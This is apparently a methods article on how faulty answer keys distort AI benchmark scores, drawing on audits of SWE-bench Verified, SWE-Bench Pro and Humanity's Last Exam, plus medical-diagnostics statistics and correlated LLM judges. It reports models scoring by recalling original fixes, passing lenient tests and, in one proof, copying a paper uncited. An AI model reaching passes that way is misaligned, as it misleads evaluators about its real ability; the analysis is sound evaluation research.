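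In general, if the AI has sensitivity *a* and specificity *b*, the key has sensitivity *r* and specificity *s*, and the prevalence is π, then

apparent sensitivity = [*a r* π + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*)(1 − π)] / [*r* π + (1 − *s*)(1 − π)]

apparent specificity = [*b s* (1 − π) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) π] / [*s* (1 − π) + (1 − *r*) π]

Even a perfect reviewer would score only 0.82 for sensitivity (180 out of 220) and 0.97 for specificity (760 out of 780). The key understates sensitivity even more when faults are rare. With 50 faulty changes in 1,000, it would label 45 real faults and about 48 sound changes as faulty, and a perfect reviewer's apparent sensitivity would be 0.49.

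The AI's errors may not be independent of the key's. An AI that copied the key's labels exactly, errors included, would score 100% on every measure, although its true sensitivity would be 0.90 and its true specificity 0.95. Partial copying also raises the measured scores. Suppose the original reviewer still misses 40 faults and raises 80 false alarms, but its misses include all 20 of the key's, and its false alarms include all 40 of the key's.

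| Reviewer | True sensitivity, specificity | Apparent sensitivity, specificity | Agreement with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, independent errors | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.67, 0.88 | 84% |
| Original, sharing the key's errors | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.91, 0.95 | 94% |
| Perfect | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.82, 0.97 | 94% |
| Exact copy of the key | 0.90, 0.95 | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% |

A reviewer that is wrong about 120 changes gets the same score as one that is never wrong, and both score lower than the copy. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) describes the same problem with AI that reads dental images. Independent errors always lower the apparent sensitivity, but errors that tend to fall on the same cases can raise or lower it. Nobody can tell which has happened from results scored against that key alone.

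Evaluators who know the answer key's error rates can use them to estimate a system's true accuracy from its measured score. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found seven published methods for this correction, one of which gives upper and lower limits instead of a single figure. Benchmark builders rarely know the error rates, so someone has to check the answers.

### The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

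SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems from the previous section, came out of an audit. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, with three reviewing each problem, and kept 500. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark, had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems still had errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

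*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports a new audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the problems.

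The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. Another 18.8% had tests for features missing from the description. One of those problems came from a change that fixed three bugs. The AI saw a description of only one, but the tests covered all three.

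The auditors found faults in 82 of the 138 problems they examined (59.4%), so at least 16.4% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty. That is already well above Epoch AI's old estimate. The total is unknown because nobody in this audit examined the other 362 problems. Applying 59.4% to all 500 would give 297 faulty problems, which is almost certainly too many. Unfair tests are one reason models fail, so they should be more common among the problems that models fail. Tests can also be too lenient and pass bad fixes, and these tests are more likely to be among the 362 problems that o3 usually solved. There is some reason to worry about them, because the maintainers in the previous section refused about half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests.

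The audit also found an AI matching a faulty key. GPT-5.2, a later model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some problems. The faulty tests therefore gave higher scores to models that remembered the human programmer's fix than to models that solved the problem as described. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

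OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. The flagged tasks then went through two parallel reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the code examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of all public tasks). In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged to be broken (34.1%).

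The 30% figure lies between the two counts and treats all 445 unflagged tasks as sound. If one in ten of them were broken, the figure would rise by about six percentage points. It could also be too high, because the engineers may have called some sound tasks broken. They reviewed only flagged tasks, so the published figures don't show how often they would have called an ordinary task broken.

Unlike the Verified audit, this one looked for lenient tests. The engineers chose them as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The best pass rate had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, but a pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so at least 75 of those were on broken tasks. On those tasks, the model may have benefited from lenient tests, guessed what a strict test required, or seen the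 original fix in training, and in each case the passes are poor evidence of programming skill.

### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions with short answers, published by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the questions were selected. The builders tried each submitted question on several leading models and kept it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions, which went to human reviewers.

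This filter makes the exam hard, but it also favours wrong keys. When the listed answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly counts as having failed, and the question goes through. If 30 of 1,000 submissions have a wrong listed answer and the filter lets through 19%, roughly the exam's own rate, 190 questions remain. Nearly all 30 will be among them, so the share of wrong keys rises from 3% to about 16% before human review. (Some of the 70,000 attempts may have been repeated tries at the same question, so the exam's real pass rate is uncertain.) The rewards also favoured wrong keys, because people whose questions got in were offered $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the paper.

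Human reviewers could have caught these errors, but they didn't have to verify the full accuracy of the explanation behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes, according to the builders' own preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Few questions this difficult can be checked so quickly.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed the errors after trying its agent on the exam's biology and chemistry questions. It then used human experts and AI analysis to audit the questions in those subjects that had no images. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading. FutureHouse judged answers by whether published research directly contradicted them. This test is sensible but not conclusive, because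 the exam allowed questions based on unpublished research. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, replied in a September 2025 revision of their preprint. They described two rounds of auditing, each on a sample of 200 questions, and their final estimate was that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers. In biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed. FutureHouse used a method closer to that last rule, and its result, 29%, was also closer to 25%. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how the auditors defined an error. Phan and colleagues also offered rewards for finding errors and announced a version of the exam that they would keep updating.

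The 29% figure covers only two subjects, so it is not an estimate for the whole exam. The 15.4% figure is a better one because it comes from a sample of all subjects. A random sample of 200 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Chinese company Alibaba, followed in February 2026 with a revision of the entire exam. Outside experts examined each item's question, answer and explanation. The project kept 668 items unchanged and revised 1,143. Two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, and a third group chose between them or combined them. The project labelled the remaining 689 items "uncertain" because settling them would have required other specialists, outside sources or assumptions that the question didn't state.

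Many of the 1,143 revisions corrected only the explanation, which isn't scored, so they don't show that 46% of the answers were wrong. Zhai and colleagues report scores for the whole exam and for the questions whose wording or answer had changed, leaving out those with images. GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on the whole exam, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the changed questions. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of the total (9.95 points divided by 38.04). The scores of most other models give the same share.

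Some of the corrections are open to argument. One question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a small, fast model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. It asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly below 1, because different calculations on the chip introduce small numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who ran the test on real hardware might defend the original. Rechecking the calculation wouldn't settle the dispute, because it is partly about what the question was asking.

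In physics, engineering and the humanities, the auditors marked most of the answers that did not pass the first stage as uncertain. Discarding these questions would leave an exam of questions that are easy to check. It seems better to keep them in a separate group and report the score with and without them.

### Rechecking only the answers marked wrong

Looking through a strong model's failures after it gets a low score is similar to discrepant analysis, or discrepancy analysis, which medical researchers once used to evaluate new tests. They compared the new test with an imperfect reference and, whenever the two disagreed, gave the patient a further test to decide which result was correct. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that methodologists generally advise against this method because it gives biased estimates.

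Suppose a system answers 1,000 benchmark questions, and 800 of its answers are marked right and 200 wrong. The evaluators recheck the 200 and find that the key was wrong and the system right on 60 of them, so they raise the score from 80% to 86%. All 60 corrections may be justified. But if 30 of the 800 answers marked right were wrong answers that matched a wrong key, the evaluators missed them by rechecking only the answers marked wrong. The true score is then 830 out of 1,000, or 83%.

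| | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 800 | 200 |
| Really right | 770 | 60 |
| Really wrong | 30 | 140 |
| Rechecked? | No | Yes |

The recheck changed a score that was three points too low into one that is three points too high. Even a careful recheck of this kind can only raise the score, because it doesn't examine answers that the system got marked correct by luck or by making the same mistake as the key.

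Auditing only one system's failures also biases comparisons between systems. If evaluators check the key only where system A failed, they correct errors that hurt A but miss those that hurt only system B. The SWE-bench Verified audit had this weakness because it selected problems for engineers to review based on o3's failures. Removing the 82 faulty problems would probably help o3 more than a rival that had failed on different ones.

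Rechecking failures is still a good way to find errors. A correct solution that fails a test shows a reviewer exactly what is wrong with the test, and such failures exposed faults that three reviewers per problem had missed in 2024. But rechecking failures gives a poor estimate of the score unless someone also checks a sample of the answers marked correct.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe modified versions that do this, but say more research is needed to establish how much of the bias these designs remove. In the example, evaluators could check a random 100 of the 800 "right" answers. If four were wrong, they would estimate 32 wrong answers among the 800 and a true score of 82.8%. With only 100 checked, the 95% interval would run from about 78% to 85%, which excludes the 86% from the one-sided recheck.

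### When the system helped to write the key

A system can also match a faulty key because it influenced the key. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias when the result of the test under study forms part of the reference standard. In AI evaluation, it happens when a model drafts the answers and people approve them, or when experts see the model's answer before giving their own.

The independent key from the start of this section disagreed with the AI code reviewer on 164 of the 1,000 changes. If the people writing the key had seen the AI's verdicts and switched to them in half of those cases, agreement would have risen from 84% to 92% with no change in the AI. They would have been right to switch in some of those cases, but the score doesn't show how many.

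The revision of Humanity's Last Exam carries some risk of this. Several leading models tried each question eight times, and the experts saw how the models' answers compared with the key. Zhai and colleagues say the experts made the decisions and used the models' answers as supporting evidence. They also tested models from Alibaba's own Qwen family, although the revision raised Qwen3-Max's overall score by 8.2 points, about as much as competitors' scores rose.

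After correction, the changed questions were easier than the unchanged ones. Grok 4.1 got 43% of them right, compared with roughly 24% of the rest, assuming the changed questions make up 26% of the total. The experts may have favoured the models' answers. But the exam's selection process could produce the same pattern, because an easy question with a wrong key would have passed the difficulty filter and become easy again once someone corrected the key. Wrong keys among the uncertain questions may also lower the score on the unchanged part. The published scores can't distinguish these explanations, but a new group of experts could do so by working on a sample of the changed questions without seeing any model's answers.

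Hiding the AI's answers from the people who write the answer key prevents incorporation bias, but the AI and the key may still share errors if both rely on the same evidence. Alkhattab and Bokhary looked at 44 studies of AI for detecting apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of them, the reference standard was a person's reading of the same image the AI had analysed. Only eight used something independent of that image, such as a three-dimensional scan to check an ordinary X-ray, a tissue sample or the later result of treatment. Two used a mixture, and one didn't make clear what its reference standard was.

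Alkhattab and Bokhary avoid calling this incorporation bias, since they found no study in which the AI's output had entered the labels. They are concerned that an X-ray doesn't show all the disease. In a study of 67 teeth from human cadavers, readers of a single digital X-ray found only 27% of the inflammation that tissue samples confirmed. If a lesion leaves no trace on the image, the human reader and the AI both miss it, and the evaluator counts the AI's answer as a correct negative.

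They work out what this could mean for an AI that reports a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 against such readings. Suppose it flags 90% of the diseased teeth that the human reader caught, and flags those the reader missed only at its false-alarm rate of 2%. Its sensitivity to the disease is then

0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 = 0.26

This scenario is not a correction to apply to published results. An AI that picks up signs people overlook would do better, and one that misses exactly what the reader misses would do slightly worse. A study that uses only the same image can't show which kind of AI it is testing.

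One family of commercial products had a sensitivity of 92.3% when the reference was two people's readings of the same X-rays, and 47.9% when specialists used separate three-dimensional scans. The studies differed in other ways, and the first covered only 60 teeth, so the reference standard may not account for the whole difference. Alkhattab and Bokhary also acknowledge that the 44 studies are not a representative sample of the field. Even so, the 92.3% is better described as agreement with readers of X-rays than as accuracy in detecting disease.

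The answer key for a language model benchmark can contain the same error as the model's answer if the key-writer and the model both relied on the same incorrect textbook or web page. Hiding the model's answer from the key-writer won't prevent this. The auditor needs evidence from somewhere else, such as an experiment, a calculation or an original source.

### How to run an audit

Before opening any questions, the auditors should write down what counts as an error. Wrong answers in the key clearly count, but the auditors also need rules for ambiguous questions, tests that reject good work and tests that accept bad work. They should count each kind of error separately because some raise scores and others lower them.

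Evaluators should draw a random sample from the whole benchmark, regardless of how any model performed. If some subjects matter more than others, they can sample each subject separately and weight the results. They can also check the questions that models failed to find errors efficiently, but they should leave those extra questions out of the estimated error rate.

Checkers should solve a question themselves and commit to an answer before they see the listed answer or any model's answer. If their answer differs from the key, another expert can compare the two without knowing which is which. The engineers in the SWE-Bench Pro audit followed part of this procedure. They formed a judgement before reading the automatic analysis, although they could see the original human fix from the start. Checkers also need enough time, which may be hours for a research-level question.

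Auditors make mistakes too. If 10% of a key's answers are wrong, auditors who catch 90% of the wrong answers but also object to 5% of the correct ones will report an error rate of 13.5%. With a perfect key, they would report 5%. Evaluators can estimate how often auditors object needlessly by mixing in some questions whose answers are beyond doubt, without telling the auditors which. An expert panel may have to decide the disputed questions, but panels have their own difficulties.

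The sample size depends on the precision required. For an error rate *p* and a sample of *n* questions, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

| Questions audited | Margin if 10% are wrong | Highest plausible error rate if none are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | 3% |
| 300 | ±3.4 points | 1% |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | 0.3% |

Auditing a small benchmark takes somewhat fewer questions, because the sample covers a large part of the whole. To estimate an error rate of 10% to within three points, about 385 questions are enough for a very large benchmark and about 217 for one with 500. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified. If they had drawn those 138 at random, they would have found fewer faults to fix, but they could have estimated the share of faulty problems in all 500, to within about six points if the true share was 20%.

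To estimate how far a particular system's score is off, auditors should re-mark its answers to the sampled questions with the corrected key and count the changes in both directions. The key's error rate alone doesn't show this. Suppose that in a random sample of 300 answers, 12 change from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. The net gain of eight means the score should rise by about 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to five. An auditor who checked only the answers marked wrong would miss the four changes from right to wrong and raise the score by four points.

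If the auditors correct the key, they should give the corrected version a new version number and use it to re-mark every system they compare. Scores from the old and new keys shouldn't appear in the same ranking. On Humanity's Last Exam, the revision alone raised each model's score by eight to twelve points, more than many new releases gain over their predecessors.

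## Combining several imperfect judgements

An audit can repair an answer key if someone can settle each disputed answer, but often nobody can. A software team might have a set of tests, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns, and two experienced programmers, all of them sometimes wrong. The team can still combine their results into a reference standard by applying a fixed rule, asking experts for a joint decision, or using a statistical model to estimate how often each check is wrong. How well any of these methods works depends largely on whether the checks are wrong on the same cases.

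### Fixed rules

A composite reference standard combines several imperfect checks using a rule that the evaluators choose in advance. Xie and colleagues give the example of pneumonia caused by one species of bacteria, which doctors often diagnose from a combination of blood, sputum and other cultures.

Suppose a team has two checks for the 1,000 code changes, of which 200 are faulty. Each check has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and their errors are independent. If the team calls a change faulty when either check flags it, the team misses only 4% of the faulty changes (0.20 × 0.20), or eight. But it also wrongly flags 78 sound changes, because a false alarm from either check is enough. If the team requires both checks to flag a change, it wrongly flags only two sound changes but misses 72 faulty ones.

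| Rule | Labelled faulty | Of these, really sound | Faults missed | Total wrong labels | Apparent sensitivity of a perfect AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 200 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 0.80 |
| Either of two | 270 | 78 | 8 | 86 | 0.71 |
| Both of two | 130 | 2 | 72 | 74 | 0.98 |
| Any of five | 381 | 181 | 0 | 181 | 0.52 |
| At least two of three | 185 | 6 | 21 | 27 | 0.97 |

Adding a second check under the "either" rule makes the reference slightly worse overall, and adding more makes it much worse. The first check leaves 40 faults unfound and 760 sound changes correctly labelled. The second finds 32 of those 40 faults but mislabels 38 of the 760 sound changes. A third would find about six more faults and mislabel another 36 sound changes. Later checks add mostly errors because few faults remain to be found, while most sound changes can still be mislabelled. With five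 checks, nearly half of the changes labelled faulty are sound, so a perfect AI reviewer would appear to miss nearly half of the faults. The problem is worse when faults are rarer. If only 50 of the 1,000 changes were faulty, the "either" rule with two checks would label about 141 faulty, and 93 of those would be sound.

The "either" rule works well for checks that almost never raise false alarms. If an input crashes the program, the program has a fault, whatever the other checks found. For checks that do raise false alarms, requiring two out of three is much better in this example, though that depends on the errors being independent.

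A fixed rule also discards information. The "either" rule gives the same label to every change that at least one check flags, although 98% of the 130 flagged by both checks are faulty, compared with 46% of the 140 flagged by only one. But another team can apply the rule to new changes next year and its labels will mean the same thing, which a new panel of experts can't guarantee. Readers can also see why each change counts as faulty and recalculate the results under a different rule. As Umemneku Chikere and colleagues point out, the rule must not include the judgements of the AI under test, because the AI would then be helping to mark its own work.

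*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared rules for combining the judgements of 14 language models. The models judged whether AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs was valid. Human experts had marked the feedback from six of the AI systems. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four models judged it invalid raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback.

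The four-vote rule estimated each system's share of valid feedback to within 2.8 percentage points, but its individual labels were much less reliable. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so the rates above imply that nearly two-thirds of the feedback the rule rejected was valid. The overall estimate was close because wrong rejections roughly cancelled wrong acceptances, and they might not cancel for a system with a different error rate. Jain and colleagues also needed the human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

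### Expert panels

When a verdict requires judgement, researchers often use a panel of experts. Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues reviewed 318 medical studies that did this (*Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*). The panels most often had three experts, and they differed mainly in whether the experts discussed cases and how they handled disagreement.

| Type of panel | How it reaches a verdict | Share of studies |
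|---|---|---|
| Independent | Experts judge alone, and a rule such as majority vote combines their verdicts | 33% |
| Consensus | Experts discuss every case | 27% |
| Staged | Experts judge alone, then discuss only the cases on which they differ | 11% |
| Tiebreaker | Experts judge alone, and another expert decides the cases on which they differ | 8% |
| Unclear | The study didn't explain | 21% |

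Discussion lets one expert point out something the others overlooked, but it also lets a confident or senior member sway the rest. A staged panel, in which experts judge the cases separately before discussing them, seems the best default for evaluating AI. The first round records how far the experts disagreed, and they spend discussion time only on the cases that need it.

In 18% of the studies, the panel saw the result of the test under evaluation. Kellerhuis and colleagues generally advise against this because of the risk of incorporation bias, although the extra information could make the panel's verdicts more accurate. They also suggest asking experts how certain they are, which only 5% of the studies did. They admit that there is little evidence on how to design a panel, including how the number of experts affects its accuracy. The standard checklists don't fully cover panels, so researchers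 have written *The LEADING guideline* on how to report them.

### How First Proof graded research mathematics

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, shows what a careful panel for judging AI outputs involves. Its first batch of problems, in February 2026, had no formal grading. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they adopted the methods of journal refereeing for the next batch.

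Mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but not published. Each came with a proof of at most eight pages, which an expert checked. Four AI systems had one attempt at each problem. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others were academic projects that run commercial models inside their own software: ProofCouncil, led from ETH Zurich, and systems from UCLA and Princeton. The organisers ran the tests themselves. ProofCouncil lost one attempt to a technical failure, which left 39 solutions.

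The organisers recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, from people suggested by the problems' contributors. They gave the solutions animal names so that only the editors knew which system had written each one. Each solution went to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June, where they could ask one another to clarify the mathematics, but each had to judge the solutions individually. The editors then read the reports and settled on a single verdict for each solution.

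| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any objections are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or correct mathematics with poor writing or citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy isn't clearly salvageable | 19 |

Some referees weren't sure where minor revisions ended and major ones began, so the editors gave them a test that is much easier to apply. The referee was to imagine a mathematician from the field fixing the error. The revision was minor if the referee was confident enough in that mathematician not to need to review the correction.

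The first two verdicts counted as a pass, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed. ProofCouncil passed on six problems, UCLA's system and ChatGPT on five each, and Princeton's on one, although its team reported that faults had corrupted the run. Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. An evaluator who accepted only flawless solutions would have counted five passes, and one who also accepted solutions needing major revisions would have counted 20.

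The editors also ruled that a comprehensible, correct proof could not be rated lower than "minor revisions", however bad its citations. One solution that passed had adapted parts of a published paper almost line by line without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected that solution immediately. A pass therefore means that the mathematics was right or nearly right, not that the work was publishable.

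In the editors' summaries, the referees rarely differ over a verdict. They were divided between "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions" on one solution, and between "major revisions" and "reject" on another. On a third, one referee's verdict fell between "major revisions" and "reject". None of these disagreements was about whether a solution passed. Agreement is easier to reach in mathematics because a referee can often settle an argument with a counterexample. The referees were also in the same building and could talk to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately. First Proof published the referees' reports, so others can check them.

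The referees' expertise mattered as much as their number. One failed solution cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", a technical term that allows for exceptions. The organisers say a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error. Refereeing also took a lot of expert time, about one and a half days per solution if all 30 referees worked both days.

For a third batch, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) had referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately. ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, but only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes the new scale, which runs from −1 to 1. A solution counts as correct if it scores at least 0.5, and a system that submits nothing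 scores 0. A solution that one referee scores 1 and another scores 0 would average 0.5 and just pass, so readers need the separate scores as well as the average. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches into one success rate, since both the problems and the scoring changed.

### When the experts disagree

In many fields nobody can produce a counterexample, and the verdict depends on who is on the panel. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) cites a recent breast-pathology study in which an AI's measured accuracy depended heavily on who was on the panel. Olayinka's own analysis compares one AI program with five readers on 1,144 selected spots in images of breast-cancer tissue. The readers had marked the images first without software suggestions and later with suggestions from a different program.

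Overall agreement with the AI was 54.7% in both rounds. Yet in 19.6% of the 5,188 reader-spot pairs, the reader switched between agreeing and disagreeing with the AI, with nearly equal numbers switching in each direction. Estimates of how often the AI would agree with a new reader ranged from about 41% to 65%, depending on the statistical assumptions. The tissue came from only five patients, and the readers had gained experience by the second round, so the study can't show what effect the suggestions had. But it does show that overall agreement can stay the same while many individual labels change. An evaluator with a panel can check how much the AI's score depends on any one expert by leaving out each in turn and scoring the AI again.

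Disagreement among experts also limits the score that anyone can get. Suppose experts split 60–40 on a yes-or-no question and the answer key uses the majority answer. Another expert from the same group will match the key about 60% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Evaluation Gap in Medicine, AI and LLMs* that a non-expert can therefore appear to perform as well as an expert on a benchmark with many such questions. They recommend reporting results separately for different levels of expert agreement, and consider this critical when the overall score is below 80%.

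In the invented figures below, the same expert and the same AI take two benchmarks that differ only in their mix of questions.

| | Expert | AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear questions (95% of experts agree) | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| Split questions (60% agree) | 60% | 60% | none |
| Benchmark with 60% clear questions | 81% | 72% | 9 points |
| Benchmark with 20% clear questions | 67% | 64% | 3 points |

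The objection is that this drops the hard cases. Elangovan and colleagues want evaluators to separate the questions on which experts disagree, and don't suggest discarding them. But they also say that comparisons are more reliable where experts agree, so evaluators will probably headline the score from those questions. Kellerhuis and colleagues found medical studies that excluded patients on whom the panel disagreed. They strongly advise against this, because it makes the test look more accurate than it is. People may also most want an AI's help with the hard cases.

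This is a good reason to publish each group's score and number of questions, but not to combine the groups. How to handle the questions that split the experts depends on why they disagree. If reviewers disagree about whether a code change will crash, somebody can run more tests or wait to find out. The question has an answer, and the AI may be right when most of the experts are wrong. If they disagree about whether a change is too untidy to merge, there may be nothing more to discover, and the evaluator can report what share of experts sided with the AI.

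### Estimating error rates without the right answers

Evaluators can sometimes estimate how accurate their checks are without knowing any of the correct answers. A latent class model treats the truth as unobserved and estimates the error rates that best explain how often the checks agree. The two classic versions are by Hui and Walter (1980), for two tests used in two populations, and by Dawid and Skene (1979), for several people labelling the same items. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses both to evaluate AI.

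The two code checks described above show why one population isn't enough. Of the 1,000 changes, both checks flag 130, each flags another 70 on its own, and neither flags the remaining 730. Those counts came from 200 faulty changes and checks with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. But the same counts would arise if 308 changes were faulty and the checks had a sensitivity of 0.65 and no false alarms, or if 123 were faulty and the checks missed none of them but had a specificity of 0.91. The team can't tell which of these three explanations is correct, however many changes it examines from this population.

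Testing a second population can identify the true error rates. Suppose the team runs the same checks on 1,000 changes from another project, where half are faulty. Each check flags 425 changes, including 321 that both flag. If the checks had a sensitivity of 0.65 and no false alarms, and each still flagged 425, they would both flag only 276. If they missed nothing and had a specificity of 0.91, they would both flag 375. Only the true error rates fit the results from both projects.

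In general, the model needs at least as many independent figures from the data as it has unknowns. Two checks sort changes into four groups, whose shares must add up to one, so they provide three independent figures. But there are five unknowns: the prevalence and each check's sensitivity and specificity.

| Design | Independent figures in the data | Unknowns | Solvable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two checks, one population | 3 | 5 | No |
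| Two checks, two populations | 6 | 6 | Yes, if prevalence differs |
| Three checks, one population | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| Four checks, one population | 15 | 9 | Yes, with six figures to spare |

With *J* checks in one population, there are 2^*J* − 1 figures and 2*J* + 1 unknowns. "Solvable" in the table also assumes that the checks' errors are independent given the truth. The two-population design further assumes that each check is equally accurate in both populations. This is doubtful for software, because AI code reviewers did worse on one company's private code than on open-source projects.

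The model is also ambiguous, because it would fit the data equally well if "faulty" and "sound" were swapped throughout and the checks were treated as worse than guessing. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) rules out this second solution by assuming that the grader does better than chance.

Dawid and Skene's method finds the solution iteratively. It starts with provisional labels, for instance from a majority vote, and calculates each check's error rates as if those labels were correct. It then uses the error rates to estimate how likely each change is to be faulty. With three checks as good as the ones above and a prevalence of 20%, a change that two of them flag has a 93% probability of being faulty, and a change that only one flags has a 15% probability. The method recalculates the error rates, counting a change flagged by two checks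 as 0.93 of a fault, and repeats the cycle until the estimates stop changing. A check that often disagrees with the others gets less weight as the cycle repeats.

### When checks make the same mistakes

That last feature becomes a flaw when some of the checks are conditionally dependent, meaning that they tend to be wrong about the same cases, even after allowing for whether those cases are faulty.

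In an extreme case, a team uses three checks, each with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, but the first two are copies of each other. The copies always agree, and a model that assumes independent errors can fit this only by estimating their sensitivity and specificity at 1.00. It estimates the third check's sensitivity at 0.65 and specificity at 0.91, although that check is just as good and is the only independent one. Because the model fits the data exactly, its output gives no sign of the problem.

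With three checks, there are no figures left over to test the independence assumption. With four or more, *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) recommends testing it by comparing the patterns of results the model predicts with those observed. Statisticians have also built models that allow for dependence, which *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) compares in simulations. These models require someone to choose the form of the dependence, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that models with different forms can all fit well but give different sensitivities and specificities. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption because language models share training data and methods, so it can give only a range of possible values.

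There is now good evidence that language models share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority answer of 100 people. A majority vote of the models was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the models' errors had been independent apart from the effect of question difficulty. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when independence would predict fewer than one. Of the 319 unanimous answers, 9.1% were wrong, compared with a predicted 0.02%.

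Kohli sums this up as an effective number of votes. If *k* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, then

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the effective number of judges is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7%, slightly worse than the majority vote, although on another of Kohli's datasets it did slightly better (89.5% against 88.7%).

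Choosing judges from different companies helps only a little. In Kohli's study, models from the same developer had only slightly more similar errors than models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs all came from different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem with newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three are worth about 1.4 independent votes.

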